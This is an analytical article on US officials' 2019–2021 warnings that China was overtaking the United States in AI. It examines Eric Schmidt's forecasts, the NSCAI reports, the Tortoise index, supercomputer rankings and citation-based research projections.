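# US defense and security officials' warnings, 2019–2021, that China was winning in AI

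## Who gave the warnings, and what winning in AI could mean

Between 2019 and 2021, several American officials and advisers warned that the United States was losing, or might soon lose, its lead over China in artificial intelligence (AI). The last and bluntest warning came in October 2021, when Nicolas Chaillan, who had just left his post as chief software officer of the US Air Force, told the *Financial Times* that the contest was "already over", as Faulconbridge (2021) reported for Reuters. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) credits it with setting records as the fastest-growing technology product in history.

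Chaillan's complaint was largely about the Pentagon, so it is too quick to treat the two events as a prediction and its refutation. That reading fits the other warnings even less well, because most of the people who gave them thought the United States was still ahead. They worried about where the trend was going, or about how slowly the US government was putting AI to use.

### The people and the bodies

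Many of the warnings came from a single advisory body or from its events. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to recommend how the country should develop AI for its security and defense. Its fifteen members came from technology companies, universities and the national security world. The commission started work in spring 2019 and, according to the *Preface* to its final report, made recommendations as it went because the technology was moving too fast to wait.

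Eric Schmidt, the commission's chairman, had been chief executive of Google. He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The commission's vice chairman, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-highest civilian post. Both spoke for the commission so often that reporters tended not to distinguish their remarks from its findings.

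The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces, for uses ranging from forecasting equipment repairs to combat. Lieutenant General Michael Groen ran it in 2021. The secretary of defense oversaw the center. Mark Esper, who held that post under President Trump, ranked AI first among the military technologies he wanted. Lloyd Austin, who held it under President Biden, called China the "pacing challenge" (Breaking Defense, 2021), meaning the rival against which the department measures itself.

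Chaillan held a narrower job than any of them. He was the Air Force's first chief software officer and later covered the Space Force too, but he neither sat on the commission nor ran the Pentagon's AI office. News reports made his job sound more senior. The German broadcaster DW's headline, *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021), could easily lead a reader to think he had run the whole department.

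### China's plan for 2030

Almost all of these warnings drew on China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, released in July 2017 with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. American officials mostly focused on the 2030 date. Esper cited it in 2019, Groen in April 2021, and Austin that July, according to Adamczyk (2021), in *Defense Secretary Austin calls for ethical AI development*.

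*Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) shows more gradual goals than the short version. By 2020, China's AI was to be "in step with globally advanced levels", with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, only some technologies and applications were to lead the world, and the core industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China's theories, technologies and applications were to reach world-leading levels across the board, making the country the world's primary center of AI innovation. The core industry was to exceed 1 trillion yuan by then, and related industries 10 trillion.

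The drafters also assessed China's position in 2017, in a passage that got much less attention abroad. They claimed a world lead in voice and visual recognition, and second place in the number of scientific papers and patented inventions. They counted the country's mass of data, huge demand for applications and open market as a unique advantage. But they conceded that China as a whole still trailed the developed countries and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Work later told reporters that a government that hopes to lead the world by 2030 must recognize that it does not lead now.

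The plan's translators, in DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, found it vague and grandiose, as such documents from Beijing usually are, but still thought it contained real signals. That seems about right, since a government's targets are good evidence of what it wants and will fund but poor evidence of what it will achieve.

China's plan also sounded firmer in the retelling than it was. At a Washington conference in November 2017, Schmidt gave his own summary of the timetable, saying that China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and dominate the industries by 2030. Defense One reported the 2025 claim under the headline *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*. The State Council's own goal for 2025 covered only some technologies and applications, so China could meet it in full and still be behind the United States overall.

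### What AI meant at the time

The AI in these warnings was mostly the kind that recognizes faces and speech, recommends films, helps steer vehicles or plays games, not the kind that ChatGPT made famous. Schmidt told the 2017 conference about a match in the Chinese city of Wuzhen, where a computer program had beaten China's top player of the board game Go. He was struck that the country's leading computer scientists had all come to watch. In 2019, Esper gave the example of a tank whose sensors could tell a civilian truck from an enemy vehicle within milliseconds.

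*Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of NSCAI's 2021 final report, gave the commission's own account of the technology. Its everyday examples were finding a restaurant, avoiding traffic, choosing a movie and getting customer service. Engineers built such systems by training a model on examples of one problem. The commission noted in a footnote that these models needed large amounts of labeled data, were hard to interpret, and did poorly on problems other than the one they had trained for. It discussed language models in only one sentence, to illustrate how hard AI is to forecast. The commissioners wrote that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose text was almost indistinguishable from human prose.

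This view of AI made China look strong. If every application needs its own labeled examples, a country with a vast number of users and few limits on collecting their data has an advantage, and Work credited China with that advantage in 2021. The argument depends on AI continuing to need labeled examples for each application.

### Four different claims

"China is winning in AI" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

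The most modest claim is that China leads in some uses of AI. Schmidt told a Senate committee in February 2021 that the Chinese were well ahead in face recognition. A few days later he and Work called China a peer in many areas and a leader in some applications in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* of the final report. Anyone can check such a claim by comparing the products for a given use or counting their users. It does not settle who leads overall, and at the same hearing Schmidt put the United States one or two years ahead.

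Another claim, that China is catching up, is about speed, so testing it requires the same measurement at two different times. The claim can be true for years without China ever drawing level, because the gap can shrink and then stop shrinking.

A bolder claim is that China will overtake the United States by a given date. The officials nearly always made this forecast conditional. In January 2020, Schmidt said in *Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2020) that China would overtake the United States in five to ten years "unless trends change". In March 2021, Work told two House subcommittees that China would pull ahead technologically within the next decade if the Pentagon did not take the steps he was recommending, as USNI News' *Panel* (2021) reported. Such forecasts are hard to test because, if the date passes and China has not overtaken the United States, the forecaster can reply that the warning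 worked. A fair test has to check whether the condition held as well as who was ahead.

The last claim is that China has already won. Of the officials here, only Chaillan made it, and he took it back within days. "I never said we lost," he wrote in a LinkedIn post that Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021) reproduced. His restated view combined a claim about the present, that China led, with a conditional forecast, that the United States would have no chance in 15 years unless it woke up.

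Saying that someone has won also assumes that the contest can end, and the officials disagreed about that. In 2019, Esper compared AI to the space race and said that whoever got there first would dominate. NSCAI's *Final Report* rejected the comparison on the grounds that AI is not a single breakthrough. If that is right, the contest has no end point, and "lost" can only mean "behind for now" or "unable to recover".

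A person can accept the first three claims and still think the United States is ahead, which was roughly Schmidt's position by early 2021. Editors tended to shorten that position for headlines. Bloomberg Law's *Former Google CEO Says China Will Surpass U.S. in AI* (2020) had "in 5 Years" in its title, but the story gave a range of five to ten. Klein's *South China Morning Post* report on the 2021 Senate hearing, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses 'urgency' in countering China on artificial intelligence*, began with Schmidt urging Washington to catch up to "China's lead", then quoted him in the next sentence saying that America had the lead.

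At a Pentagon press conference on 9 April 2021, Work said in his opening remarks that China was "a little bit ahead" in fielding AI applications at scale (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Within half an hour, an ABC News reporter asked about his statement that China was "way ahead on this". Work corrected the reporter, saying that the commission did not believe China was ahead in AI. He explained that it had compared the two countries on each part of AI and judged the United States to be ahead overall.

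When the commission published its interim report in November 2019, Schmidt said that the report did not answer how far behind China was, and Work said that the commission had tried not to keep a scorecard, according to FedScoop's *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall'*. By 2021, both men were rating the US and China against each other when asked.

### Invention, adoption and the military

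The debate also involves a distinction between invention, which means making new AI methods and systems, and adoption, which means putting existing ones to wide use. A country can lead in one and trail in the other. The State Council's 2017 assessment described China in roughly that position, strong in applied recognition technology but weak in theory, algorithms and chips.

Schmidt thought that a lead in invention would not protect the United States for long. He told the senators that China would immediately adopt whatever researchers invented in open-source AI. On that view, an inventor gets a head start of perhaps a year or two, and then the advantage goes to whoever uses the invention better. This explains how he could say in the same testimony that the United States was ahead and that the threat was very real.

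The commission also criticized the US government most harshly over adoption. Schmidt and Work wrote that the government was a long way from being "AI-ready", and that this especially frustrated the business leaders among the commissioners, who knew that large institutions could adopt AI. Much of the alarm that newspapers reported as being about China was about the US government.

The other distinction is between civilian and military AI. In the United States, most of the money went to civilian AI. *The American AI Century* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, with a foreword by Work, compared company budgets. Alphabet, IBM, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon together spent $80.5 billion on research and development in 2018, against $9.1 billion for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The comparison is rough, because it sets five firms against three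 and covers all their research, not just AI. Still, the US companies' spending was far more than the roughly $4 billion that CNAS reported for unclassified US defense research on AI in fiscal 2020.

American military AI depended on whether companies would work with the Pentagon and whether the Pentagon could buy and use what they made. In *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, Esper acknowledged that American firms could refuse, and said that Beijing had the power to coerce its own. The 2017 plan calls for "civil-military integration", with technology passing in both directions. Groen argued in 2021 that this arrangement carried inventions from Chinese technology campuses directly into the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. The plan shows that China intended such transfers, but how well they worked is much harder to establish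 from outside, because even complete annual figures for Chinese government spending on AI research were not public.

Given both distinctions, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 looks less like a contradiction of Chaillan's October 2021 warning. He had mostly been complaining about military adoption of AI, and ChatGPT was a civilian invention.

### The statements by date

- November 2017: Schmidt speaks at a CNAS conference on AI and global security, before the main run of warnings.
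- 4 November 2019: The commission publishes its interim report.
- 5 November 2019: Esper addresses the commission's public conference.
- 29 January 2020: Schmidt testifies to the House science committee, as a private citizen.
- 1 September 2020: *Fortune* carries a further warning from Schmidt, in an article by Vanian (2020), *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*.
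- February 2021: Schmidt testifies to the Senate Armed Services Committee.
- 1 March 2021: The commission releases its final report.
- 12 March 2021: Work testifies to two House subcommittees.
- 9 April 2021: Work and Groen brief reporters at the Pentagon.
- 13 July 2021: Austin speaks at the commission's technology summit in Washington, an event that Air & Space Forces Magazine covered.
- October 2021: Chaillan gives his interview to the *Financial Times* and, within days, posts his correction.

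## Eric Schmidt's forecast that China would overtake within ten years

Schmidt warned about China's progress in AI at least four times between 2017 and 2021. He gave different dates for when China would overtake the United States, and he set out his evidence in detail only once.

### Four statements

In November 2017, Schmidt was still executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He told the Washington conference that he assumed the American lead would continue for five years and that China would then "catch up extremely quickly", according to Defense One. His own forecast was milder than the timetable he attributed to Beijing in the same conversation, and he offered no measurements to support it. He complained mainly that the Trump administration was proposing to cut basic research and was keeping out foreign scientists he wanted to hire, including Iranians.

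Schmidt was much more specific in his written testimony to the House science committee on 29 January 2020. He called the American lead fragile and forecast that China would overtake the United States in five to ten years, between 2025 and 2030. He based this on a published projection that he thought "about right", and listed, with footnotes, some of the trends that had persuaded him. He also cited his frequent dealings with China's technology community, which nobody else could check.

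In late August 2020, at an online event held by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, Schmidt argued for government research money, which he thought private philanthropy could not replace. Vanian reported him saying that if the United States failed to act, Americans would ask in 10 or 20 years how they had missed it, but he gave no date for China overtaking.

Schmidt's 2020 forecast was about how long China would take to overtake the United States. In February 2021 he gave the Senate an estimate of the American lead, meaning how long China would need to reach the point where the United States already stood. He put it at one or two years and "not five or 10", as Klein quoted it. Because fives and tens appear in both, the Senate estimate is easy to misread as a faster version of the 2020 forecast. A two-year lead can last forever if both countries advance at the same speed.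 For a lead of one or two years to vanish within a decade, China would have to advance 10 to 20 percent faster than the United States throughout. Schmidt may well have believed that it would, but the Senate estimate does not imply it.

### The Tortoise index

The projection Schmidt endorsed in 2020 came from the Global AI Index, a ranking of 54 countries that the British news company Tortoise Media had published the month before. Zhang reported in *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race* that the United States ranked first with a score of 100 and China second with 58.3.

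Tortoise's analysts built the scores from 150 indicators under seven headings: talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, government strategy and commercial ventures. In Zicari (2020), *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh*, the index's director said that talent, research and investment carried the most weight. She conceded that the weights were subjective, but said that tests had shown them to matter much less than the indicators' values. She said the index measured "capacity", a country's ability to produce and sustain AI now and later.

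Tortoise's measure is reasonable, but it mixes inputs with outputs, so a country can score well without having the best systems. Its data may also have been biased toward the United States. Tortoise used GitHub, LinkedIn and similar sites to count data scientists, but Chinese programmers often use domestic alternatives to GitHub, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

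The predicted crossover had much less evidence behind it than the scores did. Schmidt told the committee that the study had "projected" it from current trends. According to Mousavizadeh, "experts predict" it "on current growth", but she named neither the experts nor a model. Tortoise's analysts could see China rising quickly on particular measures, such as code contributions and research papers, but this was the first edition of the index, so they had no earlier total from which to measure a trend in the overall score. China would also have needed a steep rise to draw level from 58.3. Its score would have had to grow about 5.5 percent a year faster than the American score for ten years, or about 11 percent a year faster for five.

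China did not catch up at the projected speed. Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy* gives the scores from a later edition as 100 for the United States and 54 for China. China's four-point drop means little, because Tortoise kept changing the index. Security Informed (2024) reported that the fifth edition, in September 2024, had new indicators and covered 83 countries. Still, if China had been closing the gap as fast as projected, it should have gained noticeably by the later edition. Raconteur attributed China's low score partly to its restrictive operating environment, a category that includes legislation and public trust, and partly to its government strategy, which is odd given how much American officials feared that strategy. Stanford's separate composite ranking gave a similar picture in November 2024, when Ray Perrault, who directs the AI Index's steering committee, said that the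 gap was "actually widening", as The Independent reported. He explained that the United States was putting far more money into founding and funding companies.

### Supercomputers, 5G, research spending and GDP

Schmidt's own list began with computing, where he wrote that China had almost twice as many supercomputers as the United States. That matches the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest machines, which had 227 Chinese systems and 118 American ones in November 2019. But a count of machines doesn't measure their performance. The United States had 37.8 percent of the list's total performance and China had 31.9 percent, according to the technology site CDRinfo. The average American machine was therefore more than twice as powerful as the average Chinese one.

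Even total performance on the TOP500 list is a poor guide to AI capability. The list ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge system of linear equations at high numerical precision, which physicists and weather forecasters need. Training a neural network takes a huge number of less precise calculations, which specialized chips do far faster. The list also omits any machine whose owner does not submit a result.

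Later lists show how misleading the ranking can be. Between June and November 2019, the American lead in total performance shrank from 8.5 percentage points to 5.9, a rate that would have put China in front by early 2021. Instead, by June 2025 the United States had 175 systems and nearly half the list's performance, while China had 47 systems, partly because Chinese centers had stopped submitting their newest machines. A year later China's LineShine took first place, the country's first time there since 2017, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*. TOP500 (2026) announced no change in the top ten that November. Yet LineShine came only fourth on a mixed-precision benchmark, which is closer to AI work. Its designers appear to have used ordinary processors without the accelerators that AI developers rely on. China was also behind the United States, Japan and Germany in total installed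 computing power on the June 2026 list, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *China's supercomputer overtakes the US* reported.

Schmidt's next indicator was 5G, the mobile network standard that carriers were then starting to install. He wrote that China had about 15 times as many 5G base stations as the United States. That is still more than three times as many per person, so the lead was real, and China has kept it. But it was evidence about AI adoption at most, because fast mobile networks help a country use AI in vehicles, cameras and factories and do almost nothing to help it make AI. Engineers train models inside data centers, where cables connect the machines.

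Schmidt also cited a trade magazine's forecast that China would outspend the United States on total research and development by 2030. That total includes drugs, cars and jet engines as well as software, so a country could fall behind on it while staying far ahead in the part that produces AI. American software and computer services firms spent three times as much on research and development in 2019 as their Chinese and European Union counterparts combined, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race*.

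GDP is even less directly tied to AI, because a larger economy has more money to spend but somebody still has to decide to spend it on AI. Schmidt noted that China's economy was already larger than that of the United States at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China. That adjustment makes sense for comparing engineers' salaries but not budgets for imported chips, which Chinese buyers pay for at world prices. Without it, he expected China's economy to pass that of the United States "sometime after 2030", which is too late to be the reason that China leads in AI by 2030. Neither that forecast nor the one for research spending has reached its date.

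### Jeffrey Ding's objection and the best reply to it

Analysts were arguing about this kind of evidence before Schmidt testified. In June 2019 Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at the University of Oxford, testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a separate body that advises Congress. Stanford HAI's *AI report competition grows between China and US* mentions that Ding was writing a doctorate on past technological revolutions. He argued that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI, and that the patent and spending figures people used to show otherwise were weak evidence. A patent office can grant thousands of patents that nobody builds on, and governments often announce more money than they spend.

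Later patent data mostly support him. China received 74 percent of all AI patents granted in 2024, against 12 percent for the United States, according to Stanford HAI. But American patents receive 52 percent of citations from later patents, a rough sign of influence, while Chinese patents receive 30 percent. About 44 percent of Chinese AI patents are never cited, compared with 19 percent of American ones. This gap between volume and influence is wide enough to matter, even though two things may exaggerate it. The citation figures cover 2010 to 2024, so they partly reflect years when the United States had the larger share of patents, and inventors everywhere tend to cite their compatriots.

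Mousavizadeh told Zicari that governments had publicly earmarked more than $35 billion for AI over the next decade, with $22 billion "promised by China alone". Ding distrusted promises of this sort. His objection undermines the Tortoise index and press coverage more than Schmidt's own list, because Schmidt cited no patents and his spending figure was a forecast for research as a whole.

The best reply to Ding is that China was also gaining on measures of quality. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found in *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* that Chinese output among the most-cited 5 percent of AI publications rose from half the American level in 2010 to parity in 2019. CSET also counted papers at 13 top AI conferences, where reviewers choose papers before they have had much time to be cited. China's share of those papers grew from 13 to 31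 percent over the same years, while the American share fell from 55 to 51 percent.

Ding was right that the widely cited figures were poor and that the United States was still well ahead at the best conferences. But China was catching up quickly in research, even by measures that excluded patent counts and announced budgets.

### A forecast from two million papers

The one measure of quality on Schmidt's list was a forecast that Chinese researchers would probably overtake Americans in the most-cited 1 percent of AI papers by 2025. This was the closest he came to evidence about invention. Cady and Etzioni made the forecast in March 2019 in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, based on an analysis of over two million academic papers. Both worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research institute that Etzioni ran.

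They took every paper that Microsoft's academic database had labeled as AI, up to the end of 2018, and ranked each year's papers by citations. They then worked out what share of the top half, the top 10 percent and the top 1 percent had at least one American author affiliation, and what share had at least one Chinese one. A paper with both counted for both countries. They fitted a straight line to each country's shares over the last five years and extended the lines until they crossed.

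China had passed the United States in total AI papers in 2006. Cady and Etzioni expected it to pass in the top half of papers in 2019, in the top 10 percent in 2020 and in the top 1 percent by 2025. Raw counts can therefore mislead, since China led in volume for 13 years before it was expected to lead even in the top half.

The 10 percent forecast was not demanding, because the trends had to continue for less than two more years. In 2018 the American share of that group was 29 percent and the Chinese share 26.5 percent. For the shares to cross in early 2020, the 2.5-point gap had to be closing by between one and two percentage points a year.

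For the top 1 percent of papers, the trends had to hold for seven years, longer than the five years of data behind them. Over that period, a small change in slope matters a great deal. If the gap had closed at half the expected speed, China would have overtaken the United States in about 2032 instead of 2025. Shares also cannot rise in a straight line forever, and a fast-rising share usually slows well before it reaches 100 percent. The American share of the top 10 percent had fallen only gradually from 47 percent in 1982, so closing the gap depended mostly on China's share continuing to rise at its recent rate.

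The newest data were also the least reliable. Cady and Etzioni used a copy of the database from February 2019, when papers from late 2018 had been out for only weeks or months. They relied on the database's estimated citation counts, but found that using only known citations made little difference. The top 1 percent was also small, at about 1,400 papers for 2018, so chance could change countries' shares of it more easily.

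Cady and Etzioni assigned institutions to countries by website address, a rougher method than their results suggest. They counted addresses ending in .com or .edu as American, which made the Chinese company Alibaba American. They counted those ending in .cn or .hk as Chinese, so Hong Kong was included in China. Microsoft's large Beijing laboratory was oddly missing from the data. Cady and Etzioni checked the .com problem and found it minor, since fewer than 2 percent of Chinese papers had a .com affiliation.

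They also thought their results might understate China's rise. Citations are a "lagging indicator", as Etzioni told GeekWire, because other researchers have to read a paper and then publish their own before they can cite it. But they reported that the United States was still firmly ahead in best-paper awards.

Cady and Etzioni always attached the condition "if current trends continue", but others tended to drop it when they repeated the forecast. *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, in The National Interest, described their analysis as an "authoritative assessment" that China "will overtake the United States". Schmidt was more careful, writing that Chinese researchers "are expected to" overtake, and he included a condition of his own.

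### How the paper forecast turned out

In May 2021 the institute released an update by Jiangjiang Yang and Etzioni, titled *China is closing in on the US in AI research* according to a CSET note. "Closing in" is more cautious than one would expect if China had clearly taken the lead in two of the three groups on schedule.

Other evidence suggests that the earlier dates were about right. Stanford's 2021 AI Index found that China had passed the United States in total citations of AI research, according to VentureBeat's *Annual index finds AI is industrializing but needs better metrics and testing* (2021). Total citations are a different measure from leading in the top half, but a related one. CSET found parity in the top 5 percent by 2019, which was, if anything, earlier than forecast, since Cady and Etzioni had expected parity even in the broader top 10 percent only in 2020. Poleg's *U.S.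 vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* found China ahead in the top 10 percent, using data through 2022. These analyses used different databases and definitions, so they can support the general timing but not a particular year.

The forecast for the top 1 percent is harder to settle. Papers from 2025 have had less than two years to collect citations, and Poleg waits three years before counting a year's papers, so a fair comparison is not possible before 2028. The signs so far favor the forecast. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share at about 48 percent of high-impact AI publications and about 38 percent of all AI publications. Its "high-impact" group follows a citation-based OECD classification, which is different from the top 1 percent. Estimates also vary a lot by source. Stanford HAI put China's share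 of AI publications in 2024 at only 18 percent, in a database where 39 percent of papers had no known country.

The same Stanford survey has figures for a much smaller group, the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year:

| Year of publication | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 31 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 24 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 5 |

The last row covers a much more selective group than the top 1 percent, so it doesn't show that Cady and Etzioni were narrowly wrong. Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, so the top 1 percent would be about 2,580 papers. The top 100 is the top 0.04 percent, which is roughly 26 times as selective. China could lead comfortably among the 2,580 and still trail among the top 100. Cady and Etzioni's own dates suggest this pattern, since they have China overtaking later in more selective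 groups.

Counting rules matter here as well. Stanford's analysts credit a joint paper to every country involved, so some of the 46 American papers may also be among the 41 Chinese ones. They list Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the top 100 in 2024. Cady and Etzioni's rule would count those papers as Chinese, which could already put China ahead, depending on how many of the 15 also had authors in mainland China. Extending the table in a straight line would put China ahead in the top 100 for 2025, but that forecast would rest on four data points, the latest of which will change as citations come in.

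On balance, the citation forecast was good, despite its weak method. Schmidt's broader claim based on it, that China would have "better quality research", also looks stronger than it did in 2020. Across all the sciences, China's share of publications in top journals had reached 32 percent by 2022, compared with about 24 percent for the United States, according to NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research*.

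The argument's weak step is inferring AI capability from papers. Citations measure influence among people who publish, and a large research community can raise its own papers' counts by citing them. CSET found that highly cited Chinese papers got 35 percent of their citations from outside China, so about two-thirds came from within it. In 2019, 24 percent of each country's highly cited papers were American-Chinese collaborations, which are hard to credit to either country alone.

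The organizations that build the most capable systems now publish less about them. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced over 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, and the United States produced 50 such models to China's 30. Yet industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited papers fell from 17 in 2021 to 6 in 2024. Part of the American decline in the table may be due to companies not publishing their best work.

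The citation totals behind Schmidt's forecast also gave every highly cited paper equal weight, regardless of subject. When CSET's analysts sorted the leading papers by topic, China had a disproportionate share of those on computer vision and on AI for surveillance and industry. The United States had a disproportionate share of those on new deep learning methods, including transformers, the network design used in large language models.

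## The commission's reports of 2019 and 2021

Schmidt gave his January 2020 forecast as a private citizen, but he was chairing the commission at the time, and much of his evidence also appears in its reports. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) came out three months before his testimony and the final report thirteen months after it. The commissioners declined to compare the two countries in the interim report, but by the final report they rated China a peer of the United States in many areas of AI.

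### How the wording changed

In 2019 the commissioners wrote that "without a reversal of current trends" the United States could, within a decade, "lose its status as the primary base" for AI research, development and application. In the 2021 executive summary, they wrote that China had "the might, talent, and ambition to surpass" the United States as the world's AI leader in the next decade "if current trends do not change". Both forecasts cover ten years and assume that current trends continue, but the 2021 forecast is stronger because it names China as the country that could take the lead. The United States could lose the status described in 2019 simply because research had spread across many countries.

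The commissioners changed their description of the present much more. In 2019 they described Chinese companies as "poised to become leaders in applied AI". In a footnote to their forecast, they wrote that a full review of the two countries' relative capabilities was beyond the report's scope and referred readers to eight works by other people. By 2021 Schmidt and Work wrote that China already led in some applications.

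Part of this was a change in what the commission was willing to print. At the 2019 press event where Work said the commission was not rating the two countries, Schmidt said it was "fairly apparent" that China was ahead in face recognition for surveillance and in financial technology, though not overall, FedScoop reported. He had "no question" that invention remained in the West, particularly in the United States. He also said the report did not answer how far behind China was, which assumes that it was behind.

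The later summary also gives less space to American strengths. The 2019 report has a section on them, which states that about 80 percent of the international students who earned computer science doctorates in the United States stayed there, and that the country had produced three-quarters of the world's top 100 AI startups and 17 of the 32 private AI companies worth more than a billion dollars. The commissioners promised a fuller assessment of American advantages and weaknesses in the final report. That report's executive summary gives the advantages half a sentence, acknowledging that the United States keeps them "in critical areas" before it turns to the worrying trends.

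The commissioners seem to have changed their argument about data without new measurements. In 2019 they thought that China's advantage might be overstated, because data on Chinese shoppers helps a company understand Chinese shoppers, and better algorithms and synthetic data would make huge collections less valuable. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) instead described a loop in which more users produce more data, which produces better algorithms, which attract more users, until a few platforms dominate. It cited no source for this. Both arguments can be true, because the loop concerns platforms competing for customers around the world. But one commissioner, Jason Matheny, was still making the 2019 argument elsewhere. He directed CSET and co-wrote a report which concluded that accounts of China's advantages in AI development and data had been greatly exaggerated, according to CSET's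 *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China*.

### The sources for the forecast

*A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, chapter 9 of NSCAI's final report, contains the commission's most direct comparison of the two countries. It states that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, that the gap is closing quickly, and that China has "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading center of AI innovation in the coming decade. The January draft has the same wording and gives the sources in its footnotes.

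The commissioners cited the Tortoise index, two rankings of AI talent and an online seminar as evidence that the United States was ahead, but they cited no source for how fast China was closing the gap.

They cited three items to support the claim that China had a reasonable chance of overtaking the United States. One was a CNBC story whose headline said that the United States might lead in technology now but Beijing had the strength to catch up. Another was an August 2020 essay by Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Schmidt himself. The third was a *MIT Technology Review* story from 13 March 2019, whose headline made the same prediction as the forecast about highly cited papers that Cady and Etzioni published that day.

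The 756-page report offers thin support for its central forecast. Its notes cite an essay in which the commission's chairman, Schmidt, made the same case, and a news story about research papers. The same essay is the only source the draft's introduction gives for the statement that China was already an AI peer in some areas and technically ahead in some applications. Citing it adds no independent evidence, although Schmidt was well placed to judge and a commission may properly cite its chairman.

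The forecast is also vague, since "a reasonable chance" could mean 25 percent or 60 percent. Chapter 9 repeats the forecast without the condition attached in the executive summary. In their letter, Schmidt and Work made no forecast and wrote only that they took seriously China's ambition to lead within a decade. The commission therefore described a capability, a probability and an ambition in different places.

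### Research, money, talent, companies and chips

Research output was the best-measured part of the case. The draft cites Stanford's count of papers at the 2019 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where China had the most submissions and the most acceptances. It also cites a study by Cady and Etzioni, as the interim report had done. In 2019 the commissioners wrote that the study "found" Chinese researchers poised to overtake the US, but this was an extrapolation, not a finding. They listed the study under two titles in separate notes, *China to Overtake US in AI Research* and *China May Overtake US in AI Research*.

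The commissioners relied on the 2017 development plan and similar statements of intent as evidence of what Beijing wanted. Their claim that China had moved "more quickly and with more determination" than the United States was a judgment.

The figures on government funding for AI were poor. NSCAI wrote in 2019 that federal money for AI research had not kept pace with "aggressive investments by competitors", but the commissioners conceded in a footnote that nobody could say exactly how much the Chinese government invested. Some reports put it at tens of billions of dollars, while other analyses put the 2018 total closer to a few billion. The difference matters because a few billion is about what the United States was spending. The White House had asked for $973 million for non-defense AI research in fiscal 2020, on top of the roughly $4 billion in unclassified defense research that CNAS reported.

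The commissioners had better data on research spending as a whole. China's spending had grown thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015, or about 15 percent a year, from a low starting point. US federal research spending had shrunk as a share of the economy, though the commissioners put its peak at 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 in their 2019 report and at more than 2 percent in the 1970s in their 2021 report. Neither country's figures are specific to AI, and the US federal figures leave out the companies that were doing most of the American work.

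The commissioners regarded talent as the most important layer of AI, and their figures on it need the most careful reading. According to the draft, the number of science and engineering graduates from Chinese universities rose by 360 percent between 2000 and 2014, against 54 percent for American ones. These figures cover all technical graduates, not just those in AI. The draft also says that China's researchers made up about 29 percent of the world's top deep learning talent. This figure came from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied researchers with papers at a leading 2019 conference. In an earlier analysis of the same conference, MacroPolo had identified Chinese researchers by where they took their first degrees. If it did so again, the 29 percent includes people working in American laboratories, who added to American strength for as long as they stayed.

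Another talent figure cannot be right as written. To show that the best scientists might be avoiding the United States, the draft states that in 2018, 39 percent of international students turned down American universities to study at home and 59 percent to study in another country. If 98 percent had turned them down, the universities would have had almost no new foreign students. They had enrolled 271,738 the year before, by the interim report's count. The percentages presumably describe something narrower, such as the reasons that universities gave for losing applicants. The draft attributes them to a CSET report in one footnote and to a Brookings Institution report in another.

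The commissioners based their view of Chinese companies' strength on market values and a lot of opinion. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was the world's most valuable private technology company in 2019, at $78 billion. But the draft's source for Chinese advances in language processing is an article about how just three companies were propping up the country's AI industry. The draft also says that even large American technology firms could not be expected to match China's resources, which is hard to reconcile with CNAS's 2019 comparison of company research budgets, where the American firms were far ahead. Schmidt was more specific in an interview for Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns*, where he said that China had a five-year lead in e-commerce systems and electronic payments. His figure was an experienced executive's estimate of a lead in adoption.

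The figures on chip manufacturing were the most concrete, but they had the least bearing on the forecast. The draft quotes a Pentagon estimate that only 8 percent of semiconductor fabrication would take place in the United States by 2022, down from 40 percent in the 1990s. It adds that 90 percent of high-volume production of the most advanced chips would soon be in Taiwan, China and South Korea. Schmidt and Work warned that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. This evidence shows that a war or a blockade could cut off American supplies, but not that China was ahead. Grouping China with Taiwan and South Korea also hides how much of the advanced production was Chinese. China was still trying to catch up in chips, and Washington had restricted its access to the machines for making them, many of which used American designs.

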